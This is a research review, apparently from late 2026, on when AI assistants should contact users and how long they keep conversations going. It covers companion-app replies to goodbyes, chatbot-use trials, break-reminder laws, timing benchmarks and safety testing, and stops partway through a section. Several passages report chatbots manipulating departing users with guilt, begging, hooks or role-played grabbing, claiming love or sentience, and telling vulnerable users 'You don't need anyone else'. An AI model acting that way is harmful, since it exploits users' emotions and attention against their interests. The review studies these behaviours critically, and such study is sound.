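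The most obvious proximal outcome is extra minutes, counted over a fixed period such as the two hours after the stopping point, to include time from users who say goodbye and reopen the app five minutes later. Extra minutes show whether a reply prolonged the conversation, but not whether that was good for the user. To assess that, researchers could ask all participants the next morning whether they wish they had stopped earlier, later or about when they did. The "later" option allows for conversations that the assistant may have ended too soon.

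Sleep is a useful outcome for late-evening sessions, and a wristband can record it. For daytime sessions, the researchers could measure the time from the stopping point until the user resumes work. If they measured from the end of the session instead, someone who chatted for another 40 minutes and then went straight back to work would appear to have lost no time.

With one eligible stopping point a day for 28 days, the trial would need about 168 users to detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between two of the replies. That is six times as many as the check-in trial needs, mainly because each user provides only a quarter as many draws. Effects on loneliness, time with other people or dependence would build up over many sessions, so measuring them requires a hybrid design that also assigns each person to one kind of ending for several months.

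Such a trial measures the effect of asking a question, not the effect of each extra minute. Suppose the question adds 6 minutes of conversation and reduces sleep by 3 minutes, on average. We can conclude that each extra minute reduces sleep by 30 seconds only if the question affects sleep solely by prolonging the conversation. A question about tomorrow's interview could keep someone awake even if she closes the app at once.

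### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a chatbot's reply to a goodbye can prolong a conversation. They began by auditing six popular companion apps, with 200 conversations per app. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, then the researchers sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. No real users took part, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells".

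Two of the researchers coded the replies for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59 percent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57 percent from Talkie, 31 percent from Replika, 26.5 percent from Character.ai and 13.5 percent from Chai. The average for these five apps is 37.4 percent, or 31 percent if the sixth app, Flourish, is included. Flourish produced no manipulative replies, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. But its whole design differs from the others, so we can't tell from the audit why its replies were better.

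De Freitas and colleagues then tested five kinds of manipulative reply on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. The software then told them to send a goodbye, and Jessie gave a randomly assigned reply. They could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one such exchange in an imaginary app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

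| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterward | Messages sent afterward | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
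| Begs the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, applies only to the number of messages, because time rose about sixfold at most. The largest increase in time, 82 seconds, is small. Some of it is also nearly unavoidable, since a person told that Jessie has one more thing to say must write back to learn what it is.

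The extra time didn't mean people were enjoying themselves. In 75 percent of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, people repeated that they intended to leave. Many kept replying just to be polite. One person, after repeated pleas, reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity but not enjoyment. The hint worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on an existing bond.

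The hint prolonged conversations most and did no detectable harm to the company. People who read it were no more likely than the neutral group to say that they would quit the app, that they would complain about it to others or that the company deserved a lawsuit. People who read the begging or grabbing replies were much more likely to say each of these things. A company that watches only for complaints and cancellations would therefore have reason to drop those replies and keep the hints. However, participants were stating their intentions after one imaginary exchange. They might feel differently about their twentieth hint, and none of them had a real relationship with the app.

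Unlike in the trial proposed above, participants in the chat experiments also didn't decide when to leave. The software ended their required time, and most presumably had nothing more urgent to do than finish a paid survey. The researchers didn't measure sleep or ask about regret the next day, so the experiments show that a reply can delay someone's exit but not whether the delay harms them.

### The four-week ChatGPT trial

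Researchers have to follow people for weeks to find out how longer use affects them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest early trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

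The randomized comparisons show that design changes how long people talk. Users averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. They also talked longer when they could choose the topic. Part of the gap between text and voice may exist because speaking takes longer than reading.

The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialized less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. This is a correlation, because nobody assigned people to spend more time. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's scores at the start, which helps if lonelier people use chatbots more from the outset, but not if, say, a breakup in the second week made someone lonelier and led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

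The comparisons between text and voice are also less reliable than they look. With daily minutes held constant, users of either voice were slightly less lonely than text users, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale, and less dependent on the chatbot. But the voices increased daily minutes, so adjusting for minutes can cause the same error as in the invented trial of moods. If the engaging voice harmed people by keeping them talking, the adjustment would also remove that harm from the estimate. Comparing everyone assigned to each version, without adjusting for minutes, would avoid both problems.

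Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent socializing. The researchers acknowledge that the season could explain both changes, since the trial had no group without a chatbot. The trial also provides little information about long conversations, because participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, barely above the required five, and the heaviest user averaged 28.

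### Attachment over weeks and months

A later trial kept the length of conversations roughly constant and varied the chatbot's manner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

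In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, the relationship-seeking versions made people 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health.

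Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The result suggests that a trial of endings shouldn't rely on ratings collected right after a conversation, because such ratings would have favored the warm versions most strongly in the first week. It doesn't show that longer conversations cause attachment, since Kirk and colleagues didn't vary conversation length.

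Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. Among its 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the word-game group, 40 had kept playing, while only 14 in the chatbot group had kept using the chatbot. So daily contact with a companion doesn't necessarily create a habit, at least in people recruited to try one.

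People who choose companion apps for themselves may respond differently. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship at follow-up. Heavier users at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, on average, and people who spent less time in person had lower well-being. The researchers explain this as chatbots displacing human company, but they measured chatbot use, time in person and well-being in the same follow-up survey. The same correlations could appear because people who lose touch with friends then turn to chatbots. The study also lost 63 percent of its participants, and the researchers don't know how they fared.

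Attachment can also carry over from one chatbot to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants at first saw it differently from their own companions, but their views of the two began to converge from the third week. A trial that recruits companion users and stops after a few days would probably miss this. Researchers should also record at the start whether participants have a companion, because a follow-up question may affect companion users differently.

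Researchers can use chat logs to identify messages that might keep people talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, it was more than 50 percent longer. The analysis adjusted for how far into the conversation each message came, but romantic messages may occur mostly in conversations that would have been long anyway. It would be hard to justify testing this by having chatbots claim love or sentience at random, so researchers would do better to randomize milder remarks, or to test whether removing claims of love or sentience shortens conversations.

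### Break reminders

Companies and lawmakers have tried to shorten long conversations by interrupting them. In August 2025, OpenAI began using reminders in ChatGPT to ask people in long sessions whether it is a good time for a break. Users can dismiss the reminders and keep chatting.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires such reminders for some users of companion chatbots. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, an operator that knows a user is a minor must notify them at least every three hours, suggesting a break and stating that the chatbot is not human. New York's law took effect two months earlier. New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice to users of any age that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and then at least every three hours, but the notice need not mention a break. The state nevertheless describes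 this as a way to "interrupt extended use", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.

Other states followed in 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists 11 states that require periodic reminders, including the four below. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* compares the three West Coast laws.

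| State | Who gets periodic notices | How often | Must the notice suggest a break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Known minors | Every 3 hours | Yes |
| New York | Everyone | Every 3 hours | No |
| Oregon (from 2027) | Known or likely minors | Every 3 hours | Yes |
| Washington (from 2027) | Everyone | Every 3 hours for adults, hourly for minors | No |

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed further child-protection bills that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

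A notice every three hours will reach few people. None of the 981 participants in the ChatGPT trial averaged half an hour a day, though companion users may talk for much longer. The notice also appears on a fixed schedule, whereas the companion apps' manipulative replies came just as the user was trying to leave. An app could show every required notice and still pressure a user who tries to leave after 15 minutes.

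The July 2025 draft of California's SB 243 that the State Assembly analyzed would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use. The enacted law lacks the bans on manipulative engagement that Washington and Oregon adopted, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Washington's law requires operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. But it excludes general virtual assistants, as Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* notes, so it may not cover the job-search assistant.

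No published trial appears to have tested whether break reminders shorten chatbot sessions or leave people better off. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that a reminder interrupts the process of developing feelings for a chatbot. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius doubts that reminders will do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. She and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a 2026 opinion paper that being told a confidant isn't human could add to the distress of someone already isolated. They object to notices about what the chatbot is, and a plain suggestion to take a break might not have this effect. California's notice combines the two messages, so a study of it couldn't separate their effects.

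A trial could randomly show users a suggestion to take a break, a statement that the chatbot is not human, both, or neither, for example 45 minutes into a session. For everyone who reached 45 minutes, the researchers would then measure regret, distress and time spent with the chatbot over the rest of the day. They couldn't withhold a notice that the law requires, but they could test earlier ones. Laestadius told The Independent that researchers need to find out when to send reminders and when to pause them. Randomizing the time of the reminder as well would help answer that.

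### When an ending does harm

A shorter conversation is not always safer, because someone who has come to rely on a chatbot may experience a sudden ending as a rejection. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported reactions like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) argues that companions lack the natural endpoints of human relationships, and describes users who feel guilty about abandoning one. It also counts the risk that a company will shut the product down as a potential harm. The paper sets out hypotheses but doesn't test them. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that the consequences of a disruption may vary with its nature and design.

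The trial by Kirk and colleagues offers some evidence that how an interaction ends matters. At the end of the study, people could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44 percent did. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 percent felt worse afterward, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent for the other four versions. This comparison includes only people who chose to say goodbye, and the chatbot version influenced that choice, so it isn't a clean randomized result. Still, the size of the difference is a good reason not to use a curt dismissal as the "ordinary goodbye" in a trial.

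Advice on how to end a conversation well is mostly untested. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), about teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends that chatbots let users leave without guilt and never express jealousy or distress at their leaving. Knox and colleagues point to some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, that grew up, found a partner and left, which gave their owners a happier ending than the pet's death. An assistant might end a conversation more gently by confirming that it has saved the user's work and telling her when she can return to it.

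Researchers could compare an ending like this with a plain goodbye, but they would have to look at attached users separately. If a suggested break improves sleep for 95 percent of users and upsets the other 5 percent, the average will probably show a benefit. A questionnaire on attachment before the trial would help identify the second group. The trial would also need many more participants than the 168 calculated above, because 5 percent of 168 is about eight people.

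## Testing timing with benchmarks and simulated users

Any trial of an assistant's timing exposes real people to messages that may come at bad moments. Before running one, a company can test the assistant on recorded conversations and videos, on simulated users, or on logs from an earlier version. Studies using the first two methods have tested AI models, but rarely assistants that message people about their own affairs. The methods for using logs come mostly from work on search engines and phone notifications.

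### PITCH: judged moments in group chats

PITCH, a benchmark from October 2026, tests whether a model can find a good moment for a message that someone else has already written. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recruited 89 people to chat by text in groups of two to four. The groups held 35 unscripted conversations, in which they discussed a research topic or planned a trip or event. Participants then reread their conversation and wrote factual messages that would have helped, for a total of 384. In 1,091 judgments, group members marked the best turn for a message and the range of acceptable turns, or said that the message should not appear at all.

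Because the message is fixed, a low score can't be due to poor content. The judgments also come from the people who were in the conversation. An outsider reading it can't tell when they would have welcomed a comment that nobody made.

The researchers tested 15 models in 28 configurations. In the most realistic version, the model receives one turn at a time and decides after each whether to post the message, and it can't reverse a decision to post. In an easier version, it also receives the next five turns, and in the easiest it receives the whole transcript. The last column of the table covers only the 296 messages for which everyone's acceptable ranges overlapped.

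| | Someone's best turn | Someone's acceptable range | Everyone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |
| Models, one turn at a time | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Models, five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Outsiders, one turn at a time | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |

When models saw one turn at a time, 46.4 percent of their messages came before anyone's acceptable range had begun, and only 1.0 percent came after every range had ended. The task makes early errors likely. If a model has a 5 percent chance of wrongly posting at each turn, and the right moment comes after 25 turns, it has a 72 percent chance of posting too soon. A real assistant has the same problem, since it can't take back a message. But the models also seemed to neglect the option of waiting. In 92.8 percent of their written justifications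 for posting, they argued that the message fitted the current turn, and in 0.14 percent they weighed waiting for a later one.

The outsiders, who had not taken part in the conversations, did slightly better than the average model, but they made only 192 placements, so the difference could be due to chance. The best model configuration matched someone's best turn 32.8 percent of the time.

### Why disagreement matters for scoring

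All members of a group shared at least one acceptable turn for 77 percent of messages, but they agreed on the best turn for only 30 percent. After seeing each other's choices, participants kept 85 percent of the best turns they reconsidered. Some messages have two good moments. For example, participants placed one snack suggestion where food first came up and also where it came up again much later.

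If one person prefers a message at turn 10 and another at turn 30, a benchmark that averaged their answers would reward turn 20, which may suit neither. PITCH keeps every answer, but counting a message as well timed if it falls in anyone's range still gives credit to a message that suits one person and annoys two others. Under that rule, even a message sent at a random turn passes a quarter of the time.

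People disagree about timing, so models also shouldn't be expected to agree with them perfectly. A participant's own choice fell within another member's acceptable range 76 percent of the time and matched their best turn 41 percent of the time. Models that saw one turn at a time chose within the acceptable range about 35 percent of the time, so they can improve a lot before human disagreement limits their scores. The disagreement also suggests that two users of a personal assistant may want the same message at different times, even in the same situation. A test that accepts only one moment per situation would penalize an assistant for adapting to its user.

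PITCH is better at testing when an assistant should speak than whether it should speak at all. Participants said a message should not appear in only 4 percent of their judgments, which is unsurprising because they wrote the messages to be useful. They also judged each message separately, knowing how the conversation had turned out. A real message would have changed the rest of the conversation, and a moment that suits the first message of the day may not suit the fourth.

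### How often to query the model

A proactive assistant also needs a schedule for querying its model about whether to act. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules using recordings of people following a headset's instructions for physical tasks, such as making a button badge. The original system waited for people to ask for the next step. The researchers marked when each of 1,179 steps was complete and worked out when various models would have moved on to the next step.

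They queried the models in three ways. In the first, they asked every second whether the step was done. In the second, they asked once, at the start, how long it would take. In the third, called dynamic querying, they also started with an estimate but asked again when that time was up. The researchers then measured what share of the avoidable waiting time each method would have saved. If someone finishes a step 10 seconds before asking for the next one, and the model would have spoken 8.5 seconds before they asked, it saves 85 percent. They also counted the steps where the model would have moved on too early.

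| Method | Possible time saved | Moved on wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Wait as long as an expert took | 35.8% | 39.6% |
| Wait 10 seconds longer than that | 23.6% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4, image every second | 32.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video every second | 45.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, dynamic | 31.9% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.1, dynamic | 27.7% | 48.8% |

Gemini with video answered 82.6 percent of individual queries correctly, the most in the study, but it would have wrongly moved on in nearly half of all steps. An average step involved 27 queries and the first yes counted, so small errors added up, as they did in PITCH. Dynamic querying worked well with Gemini but badly with GPT-5.1, which suggests that a schedule that suits one model may not suit another. The ranking may already be outdated, because the researchers excluded slower reasoning models and newer models have since come out.

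Choosing between Gemini's two versions requires a value judgment. The video version would save 13 percentage points more of the time that could be saved, but would give about 37 more premature instructions per 100 steps. The recordings can't show how much a premature instruction harms the user. Horvitz, one of the paper's authors, represented this harm as C in his 1999 rule for when to act.

Andrist and colleagues argue that models should reach low error rates on recordings before researchers test them on people, because frequent mistakes would frustrate participants and hide any benefit of good timing. This is a sensible reason to test on recordings first, but recordings can't replace a live study.

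### Scoring correctness, delay and interruption

Another October 2026 evaluation combines correctness and timeliness in one score. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that watch a scene and decide when to speak, including their own system, ProAgent. They used 200 videos of everyday activities. The assistant had a specific question to answer in one condition and only a general role, such as cooking assistant, in the other.

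Their score, PAUC, comes from Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *ProactiveVideoQA*. Each piece of information has a reference window, the period in which a viewer would want it. A language model grades what the assistant has said so far in the window as wrong (0), partly right (1) or mostly right (2). Before the first reply the grade is 0.5, because saying nothing is better than being wrong. PAUC is the average grade over the window divided by 2, and at the recommended setting each delay counts as half its real length. For a single reply with grade s, sent d seconds into a window of L seconds:

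PAUC = [0.5 × d/2 + s × (L − d/2)] / 2L

A correct reply 4 seconds into a 20-second window scores 0.93, and one 16 seconds in scores 0.70. Anything the assistant says outside the window is ignored.

A different score, from Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, penalizes unnecessary replies. Each reply counts toward one target moment. The score for a target is the best reply's accuracy, reduced for every second it is early or late, divided by the number of replies:

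score = accuracy × e^(−0.05 × seconds from target) / number of replies

The table applies both scores to an invented video with one 20-second window and a target moment at its start.

| What the assistant does | PAUC | Score with reply penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Replies correctly after 4 seconds | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Does the same, and makes nine needless remarks outside the window | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Says nothing | 0.25 | 0 |
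| Replies wrongly after 4 seconds | 0.03 | 0 |

A model can score relatively well on PAUC despite giving many replies that match no reference window. In Yang and colleagues' test with specific questions, ProAgent had the highest PAUC, at 0.61. MiniCPM-V-4.6, a small open model, came second with 0.54, though it produced 20 such replies a minute, or one every three seconds. GPT-6 produced 2.5 a minute but scored 0.41. Some of the unmatched replies may have been useful, since the reference windows don't cover everything worth saying, but few people would keep using an assistant that spoke every three seconds.

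Counting only unnecessary replies would be just as misleading. A system called Dispider made only one unmatched reply every 20 minutes in the role condition, but it also hardly ever said anything useful. Cui and colleagues tested 12 models and found that general models adapted to watch video tended to talk too much, while models built for proactive use were often too quiet or too late. Their penalty for extra replies is still a guess at how much an interruption harms users. Wang, Meng and colleagues found that PAUC agreed with people's preferences better than a score that ignored timing, but the people compared only replies inside the windows, so the result doesn't settle how much interruptions harm users.

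Response delay also affected the results. The three commercial models took 15 to 20 seconds on average to show their first words, compared with about 1 second for ProAgent. In the full set of videos the test drew on, windows average 5.5 seconds for web videos and 29 seconds for first-person ones. A model that takes 15 seconds to reply will miss most of the short windows even if it picks the right moment to start. The delays include network and service time, so the low scores partly reflect how the researchers accessed the models.

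Yang and colleagues also ran a test without a real-time deadline, in which a model succeeded if it responded within two seconds of the right moment in the video. GPT-6 succeeded 73 percent of the time, Gemini 3.7 Flash 80 percent, and ProAgent's timing model 57 percent. The commercial models may therefore judge timing better than their PAUC suggests. Still, part of ProAgent's advantage comes from training rather than speed, since replacing its trained timing model with the untrained original barely changed the delay but cut PAUC from 0.61 to 0.34.

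### Simulated users

Unlike recordings, simulated users can respond to what an assistant says, so they can be used to test risky conversations without endangering anyone. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, created nine personas with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, an eating disorder or an incel identity. A clinical psychologist reviewed the descriptions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the personas. A second model checked each line before it went to the companion app, triggering up to two rewrites if the line didn't fit the persona or the scenario.

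The personas first had ordinary conversations to give each account a history, then went through 25 scenarios, such as withdrawing from friends or disclosing financial details. GPT-5 classified 15.2 percent of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. The rate was 26.6 percent for the personas with eating disorders and 7.3 percent for those with anxiety. About 91 percent of all replies were supportive or echoed the persona, which became harmful when the persona described a dangerous plan or belief. Harmful replies were rarely hostile. In the withdrawal scenario, 47 percent of replies were harmful, including one that told the persona, "You don't need anyone else." On Character.ai, 35.7 percent of replies were harmful overall.

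These rates are uncertain because they depend on the classifier. It agreed with human labels on 86.8 percent of 250 exchanges, but if about 15 percent of those exchanges were harmful, labeling every reply harmless would have given about 85 percent agreement. Juneja and Lomidze acknowledge that their personas simplify complex conditions, that they covered only five groups and a small set of scenarios, and that a yes-or-no label ignores how serious the harm is. The apps may also have changed since the study.

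De Freitas and colleagues audited what companion apps say rather than when they say it, but a similar method would work for timing. For example, a simulated user could tell the job-search assistant at 11:20 p.m. that she has everything she needs, and researchers could count how often it asks another question. Repeating the test at different hours, after sessions of different lengths, and with different personas would show when the assistant tends to prolong conversations.

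A test with simulated users would not show what prolonging conversations does to people. A simulated user can't lose sleep, and whether it keeps chatting depends on its instructions and the model that plays it. PITCH has a similar limitation because it measures agreement with people's judgments about timing, not what happens to them afterward.

### Evaluating a new policy from old logs

Logs from a micro-randomized trial record what happened to real people, so a company might use them to evaluate a new timing policy without trying it on anyone. Suppose the new policy sends check-ins only at 9:00 and 14:00. The analyst keeps the draws from the check-in trial that match the new policy, applies the usual weights for their logged probabilities, and averages the outcomes. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) shows that this kind of estimate is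 unbiased for any policy, provided every action had a known probability above zero. For check-ins, the estimate also requires that earlier messages have little effect on the outcome.

The method fails when the new policy acts at moments the old one avoided. Suppose half of an assistant's decision points fall in the daytime, when it sends check-ins with probability 0.5, and half fall after 21:00, when it never sends any. The new policy would send one every time. After a daytime check-in, 36 percent of users do ten minutes of job searching. After a late one, 10 percent would, so the new policy's true success rate is 23 percent. But the log contains no late check-ins, so they add nothing to the estimate, which is 18 percent. If the analyst instead divides by the total weight of the matching draws, the estimate is 36 percent, because this assumes late check-ins succeed as often as daytime ones.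 Collecting more data under the old policy would not correct either estimate.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the standard estimate falls short by exactly the expected outcome of the untried actions, here half of 10 percent. This error is particularly dangerous when the outcome is a harm, such as users muting the assistant, because late check-ins again add zero to the estimate and so look harmless.

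Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies: banning untried actions, predicting their results from other data, and considering only policies that rarely use them. The third remedy worked particularly well in their experiments, but it can't show whether late check-ins are a good idea. Predictions are most believable close to the old policy's limits. Results from 20:55 may be a fair guide to 21:05, but not to 02:00. A more cautious approach is to report a range. In the example, the success rate of late check-ins could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the new policy's overall rate lies between 18 and 68 percent. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) develops methods for calculating such ranges.

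A policy can also create situations missing from the log even if it only sends messages at hours the log covers. If the old assistant sent two messages a day and the new one sends six, the new one will often message people who have already received five that day, and the log may contain no one like them.

Long-term outcomes are even harder to estimate. Well-being after three months depends on the whole sequence of decisions, so the analyst has to multiply the weights for all 112 draws. Even if the new policy only raises the probability of sending from 0.5 to 0.6, the products vary so much that 1,000 users provide about as much information as 12. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie, 2026) reduces this problem by blending the new policy with the old one, most heavily at early decision points. This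 makes the estimate more stable, but it describes a somewhat different policy from the one the company wants to launch. Wolf and colleagues also point out that blending can't make up for actions the old policy never took.

Companies therefore tend to use logs to choose which policies to test live. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022) describes a system that decided every few hours whether to send each user a notification. The policy that looked best on the logs then went into an A/B test, where it sent 3.5 percent fewer notifications and increased visits by 0.3 percent. The test did not show whether users were better off.

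Optimizing for a quick measure such as visits can make the final outcome worse. In a simulation in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026), the policy that maximized an early score did 50 percent worse on the final outcome than choosing messages at random, even though users with higher early scores tended to do better on that outcome. Lee and colleagues studied which message to send, not when, but the same could happen with timing. They conclude that offline checks can rule out poor candidates, but only a live experiment can confirm a good one.

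To learn about check-ins after 21:00, the company would eventually have to send some. It could send them with a small, known probability to adults who have agreed to receive them. The company would then need many users to get a precise answer, though each would receive few late messages.

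## Should timing tests be part of standard safety testing?

AI companies already test their models for many kinds of harm before release. Adding tests of when an assistant writes and how long it keeps people talking would cost money, delay products and expose some participants to badly timed messages. Whether the new tests are worthwhile depends partly on how much the existing ones cover.

### What companies test now

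When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card describing their safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's top model when dots launched. It has sections on jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules), malicious instructions hidden in other content, hallucinations and deception. Its chapters on safety, health and alignment have no section on when a model contacts people, or on how people are doing after months of use. The closest is a set of mental health tests with simulated users.

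In October 2026 OpenAI published two updates, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The addendum covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on which dots began to run some tasks, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Both updates include MentalHealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI built with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) points out that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies. The new benchmark also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships, but it grades only a model's replies and doesn't measure what happens to the people who read them.

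The newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), assesses biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement risks in detail. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its seven headline findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. They cover subjects such as hacking ability, jailbreaks and whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning, but none concerns timing or users' well-being.

OpenAI tests for one harm that builds up over time, emotional reliance. In this test, introduced in October 2025, a language model checks whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment. OpenAI chose difficult cases and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary conversations. The test can measure whether a new model handles these cases better than an old one, but not how many people come to depend on ChatGPT.

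OpenAI's documents on proactive products deal with content and permissions. The company ran safety checks to keep harmful content off Pulse's morning cards. Its *Introducing dots* describes safeguards, access permissions and approvals for actions. Forlini reports that LifeVal, an evaluation OpenAI introduced in November 2026, measures how well agents do tasks such as ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. After release, OpenAI also monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for misaligned behavior, such as working around restrictions. A dot with bad timing could still do well on all of these checks.

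The evidence on Anthropic, Google and Meta comes mainly from outside tests. Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated over 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of models from these companies, OpenAI and several others. The conversations averaged about 20 messages, and automated judges checked them for 14 behaviors that more than 30 clinical experts had helped define. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2 to 36 percent of the relevant conversations, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This is a large improvement in how models respond, but the evaluation didn't cover when models contact users. Companies may test the timing of products such as Muse and Duet privately, since they don't have to publish everything they measure.

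### The argument and its weakest point

The case for timing tests has four premises:

1. Some of the harm an assistant can do depends on when it acts or how long it keeps going.
2. Current safety tests discard the information needed to detect that harm.
3. Companies could realistically run trials that would detect it.
4. The benefits of those trials would exceed their costs.

An OpenAI test provides direct evidence that the length of a conversation can matter. The test, described in Morrin's *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), used conversations about suicide and self-harm that ran to 40 turns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer good responses as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. Morrin, a psychosis researcher at King's College London, also lists harms that can occur without any unsafe message, such as compulsive use, lost sleep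 and withdrawal from other people. Several publicly reported deaths followed months of conversation with a chatbot. These reports are a reason to investigate long use, but they can't show that it caused the deaths, because people in growing distress may also turn to a chatbot more often.

Evidence that unsolicited messages do serious harm is much weaker. In the clearest measured case of harm to mood, notifications lowered it by 0.017 points, and four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional health. A skeptic could fairly conclude that bad timing is an annoyance and doesn't belong in safety testing.

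Nobody has published a trial that randomized when a general-purpose assistant writes to people, so there has been little chance to find harm. That alone doesn't justify testing timing, since nobody has tested most features of these products for harm to well-being, including their color schemes. Timing deserves more attention than colors because messages can interrupt work and sleep, and because companies have a financial reason to send too many. These reasons justify looking for harm, but not assuming that it is common. The lack of evidence that harm is common matters most for the fourth premise, since the value of a test depends on how likely it is to find harm.

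### Two conversations with the same score

Dutta and Kandala (2026) argue formally for the second premise in *Mental Health AI Safety Claims Must Preserve Temporal Evidence*. They point out that most safety tests reduce a conversation to a summary, such as an average rating or a count of how often the assistant mentioned a crisis line. If a safe conversation and an unsafe one have the same summary, no test based on that summary can distinguish them.

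The table adapts their example, with invented numbers.

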